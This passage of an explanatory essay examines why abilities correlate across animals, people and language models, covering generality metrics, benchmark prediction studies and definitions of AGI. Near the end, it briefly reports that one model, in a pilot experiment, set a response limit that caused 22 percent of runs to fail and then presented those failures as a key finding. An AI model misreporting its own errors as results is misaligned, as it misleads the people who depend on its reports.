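A single cause that correlates with every task at only 0.43 would be enough to explain the average correlation between tasks in animals. That cause could be health or temperament rather than cognitive ability, since a healthy, calm or bold animal might do better at everything.

Hunger is unlikely to be the main cause of the correlations in Matzel's mice, because only two of the five tasks used food. If hunger correlates at 0.3 with performance on both of those tasks, it adds 0.09 to the correlation between them and nothing to their correlations with the other three. The laboratory's checks are also evidence against stress. General health is harder to rule out because it could affect all five tasks.

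Boldness and persistence can also lower correlations, as with the pheasants that did well on other tasks but kept pecking at the transparent tube. Because the tube task tests self-control, their results are evidence against executive control as the common cause. So is the negative correlation between the two self-control tasks in the cleaner fish.

In mice, the evidence suggests that working memory helps explain the correlation. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands* examined a receptor in the front of the brain for dopamine, a chemical messenger. The researchers tested mice on four learning tasks, injected a drug that permanently blocked the existing receptors, and then measured how quickly new ones appeared. After three days, mice with higher general scores had more new receptors (a correlation of 0.57). In a second experiment, mice that had just done a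 demanding working memory task had more of these receptors than mice that had only explored the mazes.

The correlation of 0.57 comes from only 20 mice and is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.14 to 0.82. It is probably also too high, because the mice all came from the top or bottom third of the general scores, and leaving out average animals exaggerates a correlation. There was no correlation after one day or after twelve, as the researchers expected, because few receptors had recovered by day one and all had by day twelve. Dopamine also affects motivation, so even a reliable link wouldn't show that the cause is purely cognitive.

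### Possible causes in language models

Krakauer suggests that scores on different benchmarks could correlate because models improve steadily over time, learn from overlapping text, and are optimised by laboratories for known benchmarks. He would consider the general factor closer to a real mechanism if it came from the models' common design and training objective than if it came from shared text or the time trend, which would make it more of a statistical pattern.

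However, if every model had the same size, training text and training method, these couldn't explain why some models do better than others, so they wouldn't contribute to the correlations. A shared training method can still let one advantage improve performance in many subjects. When one network learns law, history and mathematics from the same text, a larger network or more text can improve all three at once.

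Suppose benchmarks would correlate at the human level of 0.4 to 0.475 among equally well-resourced models. By the pooling formula, general advantages would then have to account for about 49 to 55 percent of the variance in a typical benchmark to raise the correlation to 0.73. Model size accounts for an estimated 16 to 24 percent in Ilić and Gignac's sample, less than half of what is needed. Differences in the amount and quality of text, in training methods and in release date could account for much of the rest, as could the tests' greater reliability.

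Developers' choices could raise or lower the correlations. If some laboratories train their models for every popular benchmark and others for none, scores on different benchmarks will rise and fall together, even if the benchmarks measure no common ability. If each laboratory concentrates on different benchmarks, the correlations will fall. Human testing has no close equivalent; the nearest is schools preparing pupils for several exams at once.

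### What experiments could show

The strength of the general factor can rule out some candidate causes. Model size explains too little of Ilić and Gignac's general factor to be its sole cause, just as white matter explains too little of the general factor in humans. But the factor's strength can't distinguish between a single capacity, shared processes, mutualism and a bottleneck, because each can produce almost any positive correlation.

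Experiments could explain the correlations better, and they are easier to run on language models than on people. Researchers could train many small models with the same size, text and method but different random starting points. If the models' benchmark scores did not correlate, the general factor on leaderboards would have to come from differences in size, text or method. Researchers could then vary only size or only text to see how much of the correlation returned.

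To separate the explanations themselves, they could replace the mathematics in some models' training text with other material, keeping the total amount the same. In other models, they could leave the text alone and disable the processes used for mathematics after training. The explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Less mathematics during training | Mathematical processes disabled after training |
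|---|---|---|
| Single capacity | Mainly mathematics suffers | Mainly mathematics suffers |
| Shared processes | Tests that share processes with mathematics also suffer | Tests that share processes with mathematics also suffer |
| Mutualism | Abilities that mathematics would have helped also suffer | Mainly mathematics suffers |
| Shared bottleneck | Other tests suffer only if mathematics also trains control processes | Other tests suffer only if the damage reaches control processes |

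The prediction for mutualism in the last column follows van der Maas and colleagues' argument about brain damage. Two abilities can correlate because one helped the other develop, even if they no longer depend on each other. Brain damage that impaired one would then leave the other intact.

The results could still be hard to interpret. The replacement text might improve other abilities, and researchers may not be able to disable a model's mathematical processes without damaging its other processes. Small models might also behave differently from the large ones on leaderboards.

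## What a strong general factor says about breadth of ability

A strong general factor means that abilities are closely correlated across a group, whatever causes the correlations. It doesn't measure how high the scores are or how evenly one system performs across tasks. Breadth, the number of different kinds of task a system can do well, depends on both, so a strong general factor doesn't show that language models are broadly capable.

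### Narrow systems with a strong general factor

The invented scores below are percentages of tasks completed correctly.

| System | Translation | Accounting | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 90 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 92 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 94 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| F | 82 | 78 | 78 |
| G | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| H | 78 | 78 | 82 |

Systems A to D can translate but do almost nothing else. The best translator among them is also the best at accounting and navigation, and the scores in each column rise in equal steps, so all three correlations are exactly 1 and the general factor explains 100 percent of the variance. Systems E to H do all three jobs about equally well. The small differences in their scores on one job are unrelated to those on the others, so the correlations are zero and the first component explains 33 percent of the variance, the minimum for three tests.

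This happens because correlations don't depend on averages or scales, so it makes no difference that A to D score about 91 percent on translation and 5 percent on accounting.

Putting all eight systems in one sample changes the result again. The all-rounders are far better than the others at accounting and a little worse at translation, so the two tests now correlate at −0.92, although no system's scores have changed.

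A task that no system can do does not affect the general factor. If all eight systems scored zero on a fourth test, its scores would not vary, so researchers could not correlate them with anything. Some batteries, including Ilić's first, leave out tests on which too many models only guess. They therefore tend to lack the tasks that would reveal a weakness all models share.

### A measure of generality for one system

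To measure breadth directly, we need a number that describes one system without reference to a group. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed one in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. They observe that nothing with limited resources can do everything, so they consider a system general if it succeeds at all kinds of task up to some level of difficulty, instead of solving hard problems in one area and failing easy ones in another.

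Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system completes. The researchers define three quantities:

capability Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²)

generality Γ = 1 / S

Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty. If a system solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, the two terms under the root cancel. The spread is then zero and the generality is infinite. Because infinite values are awkward, there is also a normalised version that runs from −1 to 1. (The printed formula for it takes the square root of a negative number for every system above 0, so the researchers presumably take the root of the size and keep the sign.)

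Here are three more invented systems, tested on tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. Each completes 60 percent of the tasks.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Everything in 60 percent of subjects, nothing in the rest | 6 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Everything above difficulty 4, nothing below it | 6 | 6.9 | −1 |

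If a system solves every task in a subject up to some level and none beyond it, its spread is the standard deviation of those levels across subjects. The second system reaches level 10 in 60 percent of subjects and level 0 in the others, so its spread is 4.9.

The paper notes that a population with a strong general factor could still contain a few very specialised agents. But it states that a perfect positive manifold would mean that every agent was perfectly general, which seems to contradict systems A to D. The claim is compatible with those systems if it is about single right-or-wrong questions. Two such questions correlate at 1 only if exactly the same systems answer both correctly. If this holds for every pair of questions, each system gets either everything right or everything wrong, so none can have an uneven profile. Percentage scores on two whole tests, however, can correlate perfectly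 even when they are around 90 on one test and around 5 on the other.

Perfect generality doesn't require strong correlations between questions either. Suppose 80 percent of systems solve an easy question and 20 percent solve a hard one, and every system that solves the hard one also solves the easy one. The two questions correlate at only 0.25, even though the results are perfectly orderly.

The metric's main weakness is that someone has to decide how difficult each task is. If we judge difficulty by how many of systems A to D succeed, translation is easy and accounting is hard. The four systems then do the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, which gives them high generality. They have low generality only if we rate the three jobs equally difficult by an independent measure, such as the time or memory they require.

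### Results for people, animals and earlier AI systems

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to a wide range of existing and new data. All the AI systems in the data are older than today's language models.

| Task | Test-takers | Basis for difficulty | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | Size and layout of the maze | 0.31 |
| Completing letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the pattern | 0.41 |
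| Recognising distorted objects | People, macaques, 6 types of neural network | Amount of distortion | 0.54 |
| Remembering odours | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 |
| Classifying iris flowers | 419 programs | Two measures of how hard a flower is to classify | 0.75 and 0.84 |
| Video games | 23 AI systems and a human reference | Ranks | 0.83 |
| Physical reasoning | 53 orangutans | Ranks | 0.74 |
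| Primate test battery | People, chimpanzees, orangutans | Scores of a reference group | 0.91 |

The letter series give the clearest example of capability without generality. Each problem was a sequence of letters with one missing. Two of the programs looked only for regular steps through the alphabet, and they did very well overall because they solved some difficult series of this type. But they failed simple series that followed other patterns, so they were less general than most of the people. In object recognition, people were the most capable and the most general group. People and macaques reliably recognised the least distorted images, but none of the neural networks did.

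A person can have high generality even when the tests share no strong general factor. No single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variance across the 23 mazes, yet some people were highly general in that they solved nearly all the easier mazes and few of the harder ones. About 13 percent of people had a generality below zero, meaning that they did worse on the easier mazes than on the harder ones. Some of these negative scores were probably due to chance, since each person had only 23 mazes.

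We can't use the last column to rank people, animals and machines, because the values depend on the tasks and on the measure of difficulty. The high figures based on ranks are especially misleading. In a rank-based measure, beating the weakest test-takers on a task counts as easy and beating the strongest counts as hard. Anyone who beats the strongest also beats the weakest, so the measure guarantees some generality. Over many tasks, a test-taker whose ranks were random would have a normalised generality of about 0.82, so the averages of 0.83 for the video games and 0.74 for the orangutans are not evidence of even performance across tasks.

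The researchers conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time. The results on letter series and object recognition support this, but on a test of learning by trial and error, simple learning programs were about as capable as people and more general.

They also found that more capable test-takers were usually no less general, which they see as evidence against Spearman's law of diminishing returns. But the law is about correlations across a group, so a measure of how evenly each test-taker performs can't test it directly.

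### Smaller gaps between a model's scores

A strong general factor does imply that profiles are fairly even, but only by the standards of the group. If two tests each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at r, the difference between a test-taker's two scores has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r. The standard deviation of that difference, which we can treat as the typical gap, is therefore

typical gap = √(2(1 − r))

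A higher correlation between two tests also means that one predicts the other better. If they correlate at r, one predicts r² of the variance in the other. The average of k tests that all correlate at r predicts kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r) of the variance in another test that correlates at r with each of them.

| Test-takers | Mean correlation | Typical gap (standard deviations) | Variance predicted by one test | Variance predicted by the average of eleven tests |
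|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, pooled | 0.185 | 1.28 | 3% | 13% |
| People | 0.475 | 1.02 | 23% | 43% |
| Language models, 2024 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 53% | 71% |
| Language models, July 2026 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 62% | 77% |

The typical gap between a person's scores on two different tests is about 15 points on the IQ scale. For the 2024 models, it would be 11 points on a similar scale. Part of this difference comes from noise in the human tests. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between tests are 0.61 for people and 0.75 for models, which give gaps of 0.88 and 0.71 standard deviations.

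A gap that is small in standard deviations can be large in points, because scores on a leaderboard vary so much between models. On the European history test in Ilić and Gignac's battery, the standard deviation was 29 percentage points. For two tests that both have this standard deviation, a gap of 0.73 standard deviations is 21 percentage points.

How uneven a model's abilities look also depends on which models it is compared with. When Kearns adjusted for model size, the mean correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so the typical gap rose from 0.85 to 1.02 standard deviations, even though the models' answers were the same. A model's profile looks flat compared with a leaderboard that runs from tiny models to huge ones, but about as uneven as a person's when compared with models of its own size.

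The predictions in the table also assume that the new test resembles the old ones. Most tests given to models are written. In ten models, scores on the image version of Raven's matrices correlated with scores on standard benchmarks at only 0.09, so the benchmarks would predict less than 1 percent of the variance in the Raven's scores.

### Predicting economic benchmarks

Zhu tested how well scores on some benchmarks predict scores on others, using a leaderboard that he captured on 6 July 2026. It listed 548 model configurations, of which 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. Four of the twelve are "economic" benchmarks, meant to resemble paid work:

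- In GDPval, judges compare two models' work on professional tasks and choose the better one.
- In Terminal-Bench v2.1, a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer.
- In τ²-Bench, it uses software tools to help a simulated customer.
- In τ³-Banking, it carries out banking procedures with many steps.

The other eight cover science, factual knowledge, programming, long documents and following instructions. Zhu saved his hypotheses and thresholds about an hour before he captured the data.

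| Question | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does one factor dominate? | Over 50% of common variance | 74.5%, passed |
| Is that factor related to release date? | Date explains at least 30% | 50.5%, passed |
| Does adjusting for date weaken it? | Share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points, failed |
| Do the economic benchmarks form their own factor? | A separate factor under parallel analysis | None, failed |
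| Do several factors predict economic scores better than one index? | Clear improvement overall and on most benchmarks | Passed with linear methods |

Adjusting for date lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, a drop of 14.9 points. The 95 percent interval for this change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall, so narrowly missing the threshold means little. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, the drop was 24.1 points.

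We can't tell from either figure how far the first component's 79.4 percent of *total* variance would fall. The first factor in Zhu's three-factor model is also smaller than the battery's main dimension, with squared loadings that add up to 7.79, compared with an eigenvalue of 9.53 for the first component. For a rough estimate, suppose release date accounts for half of the general factor and affects scores only through it. By the pooling formula, the mean correlation would then fall from about 0.78 to 0.64. The typical gap would rise from about 0.66 to 0.85 standard deviations, and the larger gap is more relevant to anyone choosing between models released at the same time.

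For the prediction test, Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. He fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the models and checked it on the rest. Release date, model size and similar information explained 46 percent of the variance in economic scores. A plain average of the eleven benchmarks explained 77 percent, and three factors explained 81 percent.

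The 77 percent is what the formula gives for eleven tests with a mean correlation of 0.79, so the average's success follows from the correlations and isn't separate evidence of a common ability. The additional four points show that a single average misses a little useful information. This advantage appeared with both linear methods Zhu tried, but it reversed with two methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores worse overall.

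Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic tasks. When Zhu extracted three factors from the date-adjusted scores, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same factor, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. But Terminal-Bench Hard, which he had classed as scientific coding, loaded on it at 0.82, and a test of factual knowledge at 0.69, so "economic" is a doubtful name for this factor.

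Zhu's test is also easier than it sounds, because the other three economic benchmarks remained among the predictors. He notes that leaving out all four at once would be a stricter test, but he did not run it. Even accurate predictions of GDPval scores would not predict how well a model does a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do whole jobs.

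### "General" as correlation or as level

People who disagree about whether AI has become "general" often mean different things by the word. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) want AI researchers to use it as psychologists do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the shared variance in AI systems' performance, shown by positive correlations across diverse tasks in more than one modality, such as verbal and spatial.

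More common definitions refer to a level of ability. Some require an AI to match human intelligence, and others require it to learn, understand and act in many environments. Gignac and Szodorai place Morris and colleagues (2023) in the second group and reject both kinds of definition. Psychologists find a general factor among people of low ability as well as high, and researchers have reported one in dogs, deer and orangutans. If "general" means the same thing for machines, it can't require human-level performance. Gignac and Szodorai also argue that definitions based on a list of capabilities describe intelligence but not its generality.

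This would give the word one meaning in two fields and make it testable with ordinary leaderboard data. But it would have odd consequences. Systems A to D would have a perfect general factor, while E to H, which can do far more, would have none. If every developer released equally good all-rounders, there would be no AGI in this sense. We also couldn't ask whether one particular system had it.

Psychologists accept that last consequence for people. Jensen held that g is not a process inside a person, since nobody can identify it without data on differences between people. Gignac and Szodorai cite one study that looked for something similar within individuals, in which Schmiedek and colleagues (2020) gave 101 people nine cognitive tests on 100 occasions over six months. On days when a person did better than usual on one test, they tended to do better than usual on the others, though these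 correlations were weaker than those between people. But a person's scores can rise and fall together even if the person is much better at some tests than others.

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) gives an example of a definition based on level, counting an AI as AGI if it matches most human experts on most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition applies to a single system and is closer to what most people want to know. Both uses of "most" cause difficulty, because someone has to choose the tasks and the experts, and an AI can pass while failing badly at the remaining tasks.

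The large rise in language models' ability over time clearly didn't require a stronger general factor. In Ilić's 2023 sample, the mean correlation was 0.84, although the average model got only 31 percent on college mathematics, barely above guessing. The models in Zhu's 2026 sample were far more capable, but their mean correlation was 0.79. The two samples used different test batteries, so this small fall may mean nothing.

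### Uneven profiles in older and newer models

Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 language models a set of IQ tests, first published in 1996, that includes 14 types of question. Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* that the best models scored about 125 on text questions and 103 on visual ones. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 percent of the numerical ones.

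A gap of 22 IQ points is large, but some people have one. If the two scores correlated at 0.475, about 15 percent of people would have a gap at least that big, though it would be rarer between broad scores that correlate more strongly. The models' results on single types of question are much less like people's. Every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern, and none got more than 20 percent on puzzles with a missing number.

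These models belong to GPT-4's generation, so the scores are out of date, but they still illustrate the problem with inferring breadth from a general factor. The hidden shapes were the clearest evidence of a narrow profile, yet a factor analysis could not have used them because every model scored the same on them.

Current models are less likely to fail a whole category, and their strengths differ in subtler ways. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher on software engineering, at 167. Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores differ by six points, which is more than its overall lead over either of the next two models.

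Models' weaknesses become clearer on work that is harder to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65 percent of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the response limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

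A follow-up in November 2026 tested newer versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of the index.

Even when the general factor is strong, models with the same score on an index can differ a good deal on one kind of work. An index that predicts most of the variation among nearly a hundred models can therefore still be a poor way to choose between the best two. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks left 23 percent of the variance in economic scores unexplained, so two models with identical averages would typically differ by √(2 × 0.23), or 0.68, standard deviations in their economic scores. If those scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference would be about 14 points.

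The choice can even depend on the battery. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to matter most, so the overall ranking reflects their selection of fields as well as the models' abilities.

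Performance also varies enormously between batteries. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Progress is fast, but the model still failed more than four-fifths of these projects, even though it can do most of the tasks on a leaderboard.

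Language models have been general since at least 2023 if generality means a strong correlation between scores on different tasks, though researchers have mostly tested them on written tasks. Whether they are general by a definition based on level depends on the tasks and the standard. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI", because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. The staff at Epoch AI would have sent all the models' work back for revision.

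A battery of hard tasks can understate what models can do, and leaving out impossible tasks can hide their limits. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from their set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

A model's average level doesn't measure how even its abilities are, and an even profile isn't always more useful. A model that met 65 percent of the requirements on every task would have a perfectly even profile but complete no task to an acceptable standard. A model that met all the requirements on 65 percent of tasks and none on the others would have the same average, and its users could give it nearly two-thirds of their work.
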